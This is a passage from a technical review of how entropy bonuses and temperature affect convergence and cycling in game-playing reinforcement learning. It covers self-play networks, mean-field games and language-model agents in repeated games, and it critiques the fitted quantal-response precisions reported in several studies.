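The performance of the three policy-gradient algorithms depended heavily on the weight of the entropy bonus, and the best average results came from weights between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries default to weights between 0 and 0.01, which suits single-agent problems, where randomness mostly helps the agent explore and can fade as it learns. Rudolph and colleagues think these defaults may explain why PPO had a poor reputation in games with hidden information, since other researchers used it as a baseline without raising the weight.

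All three algorithms divide their payoff estimates by the standard deviation within each batch before they add the entropy bonus, so at a rest point the temperature in units of payoff is the entropy weight times that standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.5, weights of 0.05 to 0.2 would correspond to temperatures of 0.025 to 0.1, or a λ between 10 and 40. The standard deviation also changes as the policies change, so λ changes during a run even when the weight is constant.

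For each run, the researchers multiplied the default entropy weight of 0.05 by a random power of 2, which gave seven possible values from about 0.006 to 0.4. They varied the learning rate and six other PPO settings in the same way. Each entropy weight therefore appears in about seven of an algorithm's 50 combinations of settings, and those seven differ in almost everything else.

### A sharp threshold or a smooth valley

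Averages over the study's runs can't show a sharp threshold even if every run has one. For two tabular learners who update simultaneously in matching pennies, the critical temperature is about a quarter of the learning rate. The learning rates in the study run from about 0.00003 to 0.002, a factor of 64. Two runs with the same entropy weight could therefore be on opposite sides of their thresholds, and an average over many runs would change gradually. The learning rate also falls during each run, which lowers the critical temperature, so a network that cycles early may settle later.

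*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) is more informative because it reports exact exploitability separately at four entropy weights for five algorithms. The table shows its results for PPO with independent learners on one of the hidden-move Hex games. The third column is a rough estimate of how much exploitability comes from the entropy bonus pulling the rest point away from Nash equilibrium. The estimate assumes that this bias is proportional to the weight and accounts for all the exploitability at a weight of 0.2.

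| Entropy weight | Exploitability | Estimated bias | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.23 | 0 |

In these figures, exploitability is lowest at 0.05. It is twice as high at 0.2 and about 28% higher at 0.02. The points are too far apart to rule out a small jump between two of them, but the policy at 0.02 is clearly not swinging from one extreme to the other, since players in a full cycle of matching pennies have an exploitability close to 1.

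The rise on the right is expected from the T ln n bound. In a game with several moves, the possible gains add up across moves.

The rise on the left is harder to explain, because a low entropy weight can raise exploitability in several ways, including cycling and sampling noise. The effect of sampling noise grows smoothly as the temperature falls. For the noisy matching-pennies learner from the section on gradient training, with a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of Heads has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points at T = 0.1, 11 points at T = 0.05 and 19 points at T = 0.02. Without noise, play would become unstable only below T = 0.0025, so exploitability starts to climb at temperatures far above that threshold.

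Fan and Farina's main result suggests that noise accounts for part of the exploitability. PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happens later in the game. In a game with hidden information, the later moves are random, which adds noise to the estimate even if the network's value predictions are perfect. Fan and Farina's algorithm averages over the later moves that the policy might have made. It lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines, including magnetic mirror descent.

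Training may also be slow, or the policy may become nearly deterministic too early and stop exploring. With alternating updates in matching pennies, halving T doubles the time a deviation takes to die out, so a run of fixed length ends further from equilibrium. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a PPO agent without an entropy bonus played a four-player card game more and more predictably as training went on. An entropy bonus weight of 0.05 gave the best playing results, and higher weights did worse. Distinguishing these failures from cycling requires a record of how the policy changed during training, not just its final exploitability or win rate.

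### Board games without hidden information

Ota and colleagues tested their algorithm, KLENT, on Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess (on a 5×5 board), 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. One part of the network estimates the value of every move and another represents the policy. The algorithm computes the updated policy from the formula with the entropy weight T and the KL weight κ, then trains the network to imitate that policy. Unlike AlphaZero, it does not search ahead during training.

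The paper's main result is a fourfold gain in training efficiency. KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% against a fixed opponent after 75 million simulator evaluations, while Gumbel AlphaZero, a version of AlphaZero that needs less search, took 300 million. These evaluations include moves simulated during search, so an algorithm that doesn't search uses far fewer of them per training game. The gain was large in Go and Hex, where players have about 42 and 91 legal moves on average. In Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess, which average fewer than 10, the two methods were about equal.

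Ota and colleagues then removed one term at a time. Without the entropy bonus, the agent did considerably worse in all five games. In Animal Shogi its win rate rose to 75% and then fell, while its policy became almost deterministic. Without the KL penalty, the agent was weaker overall, and in 9×9 Go the policy made larger jumps between updates.

With exact values, these games have no critical precision, even without the KL penalty, so these results don't support one. Errors in the network's value estimates are a more likely cause of the results. Without the penalty, the agent's policy is a softmax over estimated move values with λ = 33, so overestimating one move's value by 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 28. With κ = 0.1, the same error multiplies the odds by about 2.2 in one update, and later estimates can correct it.

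A finer experiment in 9×9 Go supports the same conclusion. Ota and colleagues tested every combination of three values of T (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) and three values of κ (0.03, 0.1 and 0.3), keeping the other settings, including a learning rate of 0.001, as in the main experiments. They report a clear drop in win rate only when T and κ were both at their lowest. At T = 0.01 the precision λ is 100 whatever κ is, and the agent still played well with κ at 0.1 or 0.3. A single update multiplies the value estimates by 1/(T + κ), which is 25 in the weakest setting and at most 17 in the others. In this experiment, the size of that multiplier, rather than λ, separated good runs from bad ones. The experiment measured win rate, though, and the tested agent always played its most probable move instead of sampling from its policy.

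QZero, a Go agent from the Chinese company NetEase, has only an entropy bonus. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained it on the full 19×19 board for five months on seven graphics processors. One network estimates the value of every move, and the policy is a softmax over these values. Each player's value includes its own entropy bonus minus its opponent's. The agent reached 5 dan on an online platform, with an estimated Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100, slightly below the first AlphaGo's network without search (2,200) and far below AlphaGo Zero's (3,055).

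QZero's choices were more precise than KLENT's, although its temperature was higher (0.081 against 0.03), because a win in QZero's training is worth at least 5.35 points, depending on the margin, and a win in KLENT's is worth 1. If a win is rescaled to 1 in both, λ is at least 66 for QZero and 33 for KLENT. A move that lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point is then about a quarter as likely as the best move for QZero, and about half as likely for KLENT.

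Liu and Wang did not tune the temperature. They had planned to lower it as the policy approached equilibrium, but the agent was still improving steadily after five months, so they kept the temperature constant while the learning rate fell. They suspect that training without the bonus would work less well, but didn't try it. They measured only playing strength, and in games against people the agent chose the move with the highest value, so the results are weak evidence of whether its softmax policy had settled or was near equilibrium.

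Ota and colleagues tested a similar method, a version of KLENT with no KL penalty and with entropy counted in the returns. It won only 14% of its 9×9 Go games after 800 million evaluations, compared with 89% for the full algorithm. QZero may have avoided this poor result because it acts on a running average of its weights, which moves only 0.1% of the way toward the current weights at each step. This slows changes in the policy, as a KL penalty does. QZero also began by learning from final game results instead of its own value estimates. In three attempts without this first stage, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Theories in which agents receive exact payoffs don't cover this kind of failure.

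### Lowering the temperature during training

Many designers start with a strong entropy bonus and weaken it during training to bring the policy closer to Nash equilibrium. As the bonus weakens, the updates have to shrink too, as with tabular agents.

Ataraxos, the Stratego agent of Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, starts self-play with strong regularisation (a high temperature) and large updates, then reduces both together. According to its designers, keeping update size in proportion to regularisation damps cycles, and starting with large updates saves time. After training that cost a few thousand dollars, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. The agent also searched ahead during the match, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the schedule alone. Nor does it separate the effects of temperature and update size, since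 they fell together.

Later tests suggest that the exact schedule matters little. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three pairs of schedules for the learning rate and the entropy weight in a strategy game with hidden information, and all three led to similar ratings, though each pair had only one run. The paper suggests that the range of a schedule matters more than its shape, and reports that lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to about 0.00002 was safe. *FootsiesGym* (2026) compares PPO agents in a two-player fighting game. Agents whose large entropy weight fell during training performed about as well in direct play as agents with a constant weight.

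Head-to-head results can hide differences in exploitability. Two agents can draw even if one has a weakness that neither has learned to exploit. So a constant weight that performs as well as a falling one in matches may still leave the agent further from equilibrium.

### Very large populations

Of the experiments here, those in Cui and Koeppl's *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) came closest to testing how temperature affects convergence. Their method for mean-field games holds the population fixed, finds the softmax policy against it, replaces the population with the one this policy produces, and repeats. This is full-replacement updating applied to whole policies.

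They first prove that the method can't rely on exact best responses. In any finite mean-field game where the population's behaviour affects the response, always picking the best action makes the update jump, so it can't shrink all differences. With softmax, the update does shrink differences if the temperature is high enough. For a uniform starting policy, their sufficient temperature is n(n − 1)/2 times two constants, where n is the number of actions. One constant measures how strongly the population affects action values, and the other how strongly a policy affects the population. This temperature grows with the square of n, while Wang's bound for games with a single state has no such factor. A second theorem shows that as the temperature goes to zero, the rest points approach Nash equilibria for large numbers of agents. However, a temperature high enough to ensure that the update shrinks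 differences may not be low enough to bring the rest points close to Nash equilibria.

In the simplest experiment, agents go left or right, and each loses an amount that depends on how many others went the same way. The theorem guarantees convergence above T = 1, and Cui and Koeppl observed it from about T = 0.7 upward. With equal penalties on the two sides, this is the two-road game, where the threshold for convergence is exactly T = 0.5. Doubling the penalty on one side raises the threshold to about 0.73.

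In an epidemic model, the method took longer to converge as the temperature fell, and it cycled at the lowest temperature, as the eigenvalue test implies. Some of the cycling runs had lower exploitability than runs that converged, but there was no way to know in advance when to stop them. At high temperatures the policy approached its uniform starting point, which is easy to exploit.

Cui and Koeppl then replaced exact calculation with deep Q-networks, which estimate action values from experience. They used the same training settings at every temperature and averaged over five seeds. The networks needed a higher temperature to converge than the exact method. Errors in the estimated values are one likely reason. The networks also ran for fewer rounds, 50 instead of 10,000 in the epidemic model, so some of the difference may come from unfinished convergence. In a taxi game too large for exact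 calculation, play oscillated between two modes, and no temperature made the method both converge and perform well.

Repeatedly updating the reference policy helped in the exact calculations. In the epidemic model, it reduced the lowest exploitability from 0.281 with a uniform reference to 0.068. Cui and Koeppl didn't try this with deep networks, where it would have required solving a learning problem many times.

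*Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (2025) measures exploitability in crowd-avoidance games at two regularisation weights, 0.05 and 0.3, with a constant step size for the population update. Testing two weights allows a comparison of strong and weak regularisation but is not enough to locate a threshold between them.

### An experiment that would test the theory

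A direct test needs a game whose critical precision is known and does not depend on the network, such as rock-paper-scissors with a tie payoff γ. The section on gradient training defined E as the smallest squared weight change that would produce a given deviation. When a network plays against a copy of itself, E changes near the uniform mix at a rate of 2(γ − 3T) times the squared length of the deviation. This rate does not depend on the rotation or the architecture. At γ = 0.5, small deviations therefore shrink when λ is below 6 and grow when it is above 6, for any full-rank network that takes small enough steps.

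Ordinary rock-paper-scissors (γ = 0) and the two-action coordination game make good comparisons. The table gives the critical λ when tabular scores follow the exact gradient with a constant learning rate.

| Learning rate | Tie pays 0 | Tie pays 0.5 | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 5.8 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 6.0 | 2 |

The individual thresholds would shift in a network, but the pattern should remain. Lowering the learning rate should remove the threshold in the first game, raise it to 6 in the second and leave it unchanged in the third. If networks cycled at some other precision that didn't depend on the learning rate, the theory would be missing something about how they learn.

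The experimenters would have to leave out several standard features of game-playing code, at least initially. They would keep the learning rate constant during each run and leave the payoff estimates unnormalised, so that the entropy weight is 1/λ. They would also use plain gradient steps instead of Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales every step. Then they would start the network close to the QRE, raise λ in small increments and record whether the network's distance from the QRE shrinks or grows.

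The experimenters would also need large batches. Just below the threshold, deviations die out very slowly and noise keeps creating new ones, so a stable policy can appear to cycle. Repeating the runs with larger batches would show whether the cycle is real, because fluctuations due to noise shrink as the batch grows, while a true cycle keeps its size. The experimenters could then add normalisation, Adam and PPO's limit on policy changes one at a time, and move on to a small poker game whose QRE they can compute.

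Several existing experiments include parts of this design. Cui and Koeppl varied only the temperature and measured convergence, but they replaced the whole policy in every round, so their results don't cover gradual training. Ota and colleagues varied T and κ separately, in a game for which theory gives no threshold. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tries 14 entropy weights between 0 and 32 with one base learning rate, both with and without annealing, and picks the setting with the lowest final exploitability. Recording the policy's path in each run would make this grid close to a threshold test.

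*DICE* (2026) applies the QRE framework to language-model agents that have to coordinate. Each agent has its own temperature, here the weight on an entropy bonus. *DICE* proves that the QRE is unique if the temperatures are high enough to outweigh the agents' influence on one another's action values. It bounds that influence by (2 − d)R/(1 − d)², where R is the largest reward and d is the discount factor.

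With R = 1 and d = 0.9, the bound is 110, although no action value can exceed 10 in size. At a temperature of 110, an agent would choose its best action at most 1.2 times as often as its worst. The required temperature also rises with the number of agents. The actual influence in a given game may be far below the bound, and *DICE* has a much weaker condition for agents that affect each other only loosely. The rock-paper-scissors test would also work for a language model if the experimenters read the probability of each action directly from the model's output and apply the entropy bonus to those probabilities.

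## Measurements of play between language-model agents

The networks in the last section changed their weights as they played. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before people use it, so a deployed agent can adapt to an opponent only through in-context learning, which means using the text it is given, such as a record of earlier rounds. The model's final softmax acts on scores for the next token (a word or part of a word), and these scores come from training on text, not from payoffs. The agent may still respond to payoffs roughly as the logit rule describes, but only measurement can show whether it does.

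### From token scores to a precision

Suppose a model names its action with a single token. Write z(a) for the score of the token for action a, and τ for the sampling temperature. The model picks a with probability proportional to exp(z(a)/τ). This is a logit response only if the scores rise in proportion to the payoffs. A less demanding assumption is

z(a) = c·u(a) + b(a),

where c measures how strongly payoffs affect the scores, and b(a) is a preference unrelated to payoffs, such as a trained inclination to cooperate. The precision is then λ = c/τ, but the temperature divides b as well. Suppose action A earns 0.5 more than B, c is 2, and the model has a bias of 1.5 towards B. It chooses A 38% of the time at τ = 1 and 8% of the time at τ = 0.2, so lowering the temperature moves it away from its best response.

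Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and τ affects every token of that reasoning. The probability of an action is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and no simple formula relates it to τ.

Whether play settles also depends on how much of the game an agent remembers. Agents who respond to the average of all past play converge in two-player zero-sum games at every precision, but agents who see only the last m rounds behave differently. Suppose two of them play matching pennies, each with the logit response to the other's average play over those rounds. Near 50:50, a deviation that turns by an angle θ per round neither grows nor shrinks if

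iλ · [average of exp(−ikθ) for k = 1 to m] = 1.

The smallest λ that solves this equation is m·tan[π/(2m + 2)], at θ = π/(m + 1). This critical precision is 1 for m = 1, as under full replacement, and 1.44 for m = 10. It never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, however long the window. Just above the critical precision, play cycles with a period of about 2(m + 1) rounds, which is 22 rounds for m = 10. Play is much more stable under gradual forgetting, with a critical precision of 4.36 for agents that move a tenth of the way to their logit response each round.

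### Precisions fitted to the models' choices

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, collected 1,855 games among seven language models and fitted λ to a bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the bluffing game, each player draws a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Players also set a threshold and challenge any claim that reaches it. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A challenger who is wrong loses 2, and the honest player gains 2. In the computed Nash equilibrium, players who hold 1 or 2 always bluff and the others never do.

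| Model | Fitted λ in the bluffing game | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73–1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93–1.31 |

The other two models, Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, have no estimate because they used up their token limit on hidden reasoning and mostly returned empty answers.

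These estimates use a payoff index from an earlier version of the study, so they don't measure responses to the game's actual payoffs. The index credits players with the value of their claim, although the real game doesn't. It also needs a belief about how often the opponent challenges, which a fixed rule starts at 40% and then adjusts to follow the opponent's thresholds. At 40%, a player who holds 1 gains 1.96 on the index by claiming 6, but above about 56%, honesty scores better. A different belief rule could therefore change the fitted λ a good deal even if the models played the same way.

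The estimates all use data from a sampling temperature of 1. Because λ = c/τ, they combine a model's own sensitivity to payoffs (c) with the temperature the experimenters chose (τ). Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tried other temperatures, but with only ten games per setting, which they consider too few to separate c from τ. They conclude that λ here only summarises the data and doesn't measure rationality.

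The estimates also failed a predictive test, in which one constant bluff rate for each model predicted held-out choices at least as well as every QRE and equilibrium formula it was compared with. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fitted λ was essentially zero for every model with usable data, although the models cooperated in about nine out of ten rounds. The fit doesn't allow negative λ, so an estimate of zero means that the models' choices scored no better on the payoff index than coin tosses would have.

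A prompt's wording can affect play more than the payoffs do. With a narrative prompt that used the word "bluff", GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers (3 or less) when it played against itself. With two drier descriptions of the same game, it bluffed on 67% and 65%. Claude Haiku bluffed on 58% to 59% under all three prompts. In the formula above, the new wording must have changed GPT-4o-mini's b or c, and a λ fitted under one prompt wouldn't predict its play under another.

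Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, compare GPT-5 with people. They collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six versions of the model in twelve two-action games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had earlier given to human players. Each game has only one Nash equilibrium, which is mixed. The table shows the average KL divergence between observed play and the best-fitting prediction, where lower is better.

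| Players | Logit QRE | Correlated QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Two models | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| One person and one model | 0.089 | 0.100 |

The logit QRE fits the models about 26 times worse than it fits people. In the correlated QRE, which the paper introduces, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. The amount a player can gain by disobeying each recommendation is capped, and the prediction is the most random joint behaviour that respects the caps. The correlated QRE fits slightly better than the logit QRE in the first two rows, but in a two-action game it has four adjustable caps, while the frequencies of the four outcomes contain only three free numbers. The logit QRE has one adjustable number. Both scores are for the data used in the fitting, so they don't show which QRE would predict new play better.

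No person played against a model in the last row. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of human choices by those of the models, which makes the two sides independent. This gives the logit QRE an advantage in that row, because it assumes independence. Some GPT-5 models also choose with very high precision. In a three-action game with one pure equilibrium, three of the pairings played the equilibrium 98% to 99% of the time. Data like these can show that λ is high, but they give a poor estimate of its value.

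*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) fits a related choice model to language models. A player with depth of reasoning k has precision λ = γk, where γ adjusts for the context of the game. According to Pechon-Elkins and Chun, the study covers 22 language models and 13 one-shot games. In this kind of model, players respond only to shallower players, so the prediction is built up one depth at a time from random choice at depth zero. Shallower players don't respond to deeper ones, so there is no rest point that could become unstable.

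One-shot data can show how sharply a model responds to payoffs under one prompt. To learn whether play settles, researchers need data from agents that play each other repeatedly and see the results of earlier rounds.

### Play over repeated rounds

In the first version of their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported that bluffing converged to within 4% of an equilibrium rate, but they later found that this result came largely from missing data. When a model returned an empty answer, the software recorded an honest claim of 1, and Kimi K2 returned empty answers in 1,274 of 1,280 cases. Among real answers, the bluff rate on low numbers was 57%, 64%, 60%, 48% and 52% in successive pairs of rounds, and did not clearly approach the equilibrium rate of two-thirds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stayed between 89% and 95% over fifteen rounds. Both series average over many pairs of models,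 so they could look flat even if individual pairs were cycling out of step with each other.

Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closest to testing how sampling temperature affects play over time. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Combining these with two levels of weight precision, models with and without instruction training, and three prompts gave 360 settings. Groups of four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to each member per token contributed.

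People in the same game lowered their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. The largest model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature, even when the prompt identified the final round. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of play suited to the type of game and don't recalculate it during the game.

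Higher temperatures spread out the first-round contributions, but around a single peak, whereas people's choices cluster at several points. Pooling agents with different settings came closer to the human spread. On Teo's measure, the spread was 0.109 for a single setting, 0.179 for the pool and 0.200 for people. In a separate game where players guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, the largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature. Its token scores were evidently so lopsided that changing τ from 0.2 to 1.3 had almost no effect on precision.

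The public goods game can't be used to find a critical precision, however, because an agent loses a net 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes, whatever the others do. Its logit response to the payoffs within a round is therefore the same in every round, and the QRE is unique at any λ. A logit player's contributions would stay flat, so the decline in human contributions needs another explanation, such as people learning that others contribute less than they expected.

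Teo also told agents the average contribution of the others and measured how their own contribution changed with it, which is closer to the quantity used in the stability theory. For the largest model, each extra token in the others' average raised its own contribution by 0.55, 0.70, 0.57, 0.49 and 0.47 tokens as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.3. If the precision were proportional to 1/τ, it would be 6.5 times as high at the lowest temperature as at the highest, but these slopes show no such trend. All of them are below 1, so if agents responded to each other's actual contributions in this way, a shared deviation would shrink by at least 30% per round and play would settle. The same measurement would be more informative in a game with cycles.

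No published experiment appears to have varied the sampling temperature in a game with a known critical precision and recorded whether play between language models settles. Experimenters could do this with matching pennies. They could tell a model how often its opponent plays Heads, read the model's own probability of Heads from its output, and estimate λ from how steeply the second changes with the first. Two copies could then play each other, each seeing only the last ten rounds. If the agents weight those rounds equally, play should settle when λ is below 1.44 and cycle roughly every 22 rounds when λ is slightly above it. Raising the temperature should stop the cycle if it lowers λ enough.

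### Convergence by sampling beliefs

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, obtains convergence without a precision parameter. Each agent keeps a list of strategies its opponent might be following, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because language models sample their answers.

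The randomness reduces an agent's payoff only slightly once the agent is nearly sure of its opponent's strategy. Kang scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and proves that an agent loses at most 1 − Σp², where p runs over the probabilities on its list. This bound is the chance that two independent draws from the list differ. It is 0.18 for probabilities of 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 for 99% and 1%. A logit player at fixed λ keeps making the same share of mistakes, whereas these agents make fewer as evidence accumulates. By the theorem, play along the path that the agents actually take eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

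Compte objected to a similar idea, that precision rises with experience, because old observations mislead agents whose opponents are changing. Kang's answer is that agents learn the opponent's whole strategy, meaning the rule that turns past play into new actions. This rule can stay the same while the actions change. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The game must not belong to a class that economists call MM\* games. In this class, every player who commits to one action and faces a best response earns less than it could guarantee by randomising. In matching pennies, the committed player gets −1 and the randomising player 0, so the theorem excludes it, along with rock-paper-scissors.
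- Each agent's list must contain the opponent's true strategy, with a positive probability.
- Evidence from actual play must eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response.
- Each agent must carry out the plan that it has selected.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because the opponent also draws strategies at random and updates its beliefs, and its true strategy includes that whole procedure. Kang's experiments use lists of simple deterministic strategies, which meet the assumption only if the opponent follows one of them.

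Kang tested the theory with pairs of identical Qwen 3.5-27B agents in five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game and a seller–buyer game. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, and Kang ran every condition 20 times. Some agents chose directly with their reasoning switched off, some predicted the opponent's next move and then responded, and some used belief sampling. In belief sampling, the model only named the opponent's likely strategy, and a separate procedure simulated the possible replies and picked the best. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which play matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games.

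| Test | Direct choice | Predict, then respond | Belief sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, known payoffs | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative equilibrium named in the prompt, known payoffs | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, unknown payoffs | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90–100% |
| Cooperative equilibrium named in the prompt, unknown payoffs | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

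The "any equilibrium" test is easy to pass. In the four games with two actions per player, two of the four possible outcomes count as successes, so agents choosing by coin toss would score 50%. The cooperative test is harder, but the prompt names the target and tells agents to expect their opponent to follow it. Kang therefore interprets success on this test as agents carrying out a plan when their beliefs are favourable.

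The "any equilibrium" test can't distinguish belief sampling from a high-precision logit response, because the one-shot equilibria in the same four games are strict. Each therefore has a stable QRE nearby at high λ, where logit players could also settle. The cooperative results are different, because a player who considered only the current round would have no reason to keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Every test used a single model and didn't vary precision, so none could find a threshold.

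### Imposing a logit rule on language models

*DICE* avoids having to fit λ by building the logit rule into the system. In one version, the language models stay frozen, and a small trained network chooses among a few settings for each model, such as its sampling temperature and whether it can use tools. The network picks each setting with probability proportional to exp(estimated value/T), so T, which is separate from the sampling temperature, is 1/λ by design. A second version fine-tunes the models themselves, with an entropy bonus on each token.

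*DICE* proves that the QRE is unique if the lowest temperature T exceeds L, a number that measures how strongly the agents reinforce one another. When all agents change their strategies slightly, the change in each action's payoff can be multiplied by the change in its probability, and the products added up over all actions and agents. L is the largest possible ratio of this total to the squared size of the strategy change, where the size of an agent's change is the sum of its absolute changes in probability.

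The paper checks this in a coordination game where both players earn 1 if they choose the first action, 0.7 if they choose the second, and nothing if they differ. If both players raise the probability of the first action by x, the total is 3.4x² and the squared size is 8x², so L is 0.425. Wang's condition gives the same number. Computing all the equilibria shows that three of them merge into one at T = 0.261, or λ of about 3.8, so the guarantee requires a temperature about 1.6 times as high as necessary. By the paper's own definition, zero-sum games have L = 0. The paper describes L = 0 as the fully cooperative case, but this game is fully cooperative and its L is 0.425.

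The condition was harder to check with language models. L was estimated during training only in a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, played by two frozen Qwen3-4B models, each with a small trained decision network. The lowest temperature exceeded the estimate of L after about 20 training iterations, and the margin settled at 0.074. With the logit rule, the gap to the best performance shrank exponentially, while training without an entropy bonus kept oscillating. This is evidence that a bonus helps, but it compares some regularisation with none. The experiment doesn't show that instability begins when the margin turns negative, because the temperature was never lowered that far.

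The size of the margin is also puzzling. The default temperatures are 0.1 and 0.01, and a margin measured from the lower one can't exceed 0.01 unless L is negative. The Hanabi figure makes sense only if those runs used a higher minimum temperature or the estimate of L was negative.

On the large reasoning and planning benchmarks, *DICE* tracks how far the policies move in each update and how far they drift from the original model. It doesn't estimate L there, because calculating how each agent's gradients depend on the other agents through the full language models would have taken too much computation. Small movements are necessary for stability, according to the paper, but they don't prove that the equilibrium is unique.

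The accuracy gains on these benchmarks are weak evidence about the condition. With one attempt per problem, the frozen-model version averaged 79.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 78.5% for three agents with fixed settings. Choosing the best of eight attempts added another 1.4 points. Most of these tasks end after a single turn, so the agents cannot settle or cycle while solving them, and any instability would have to appear during training.
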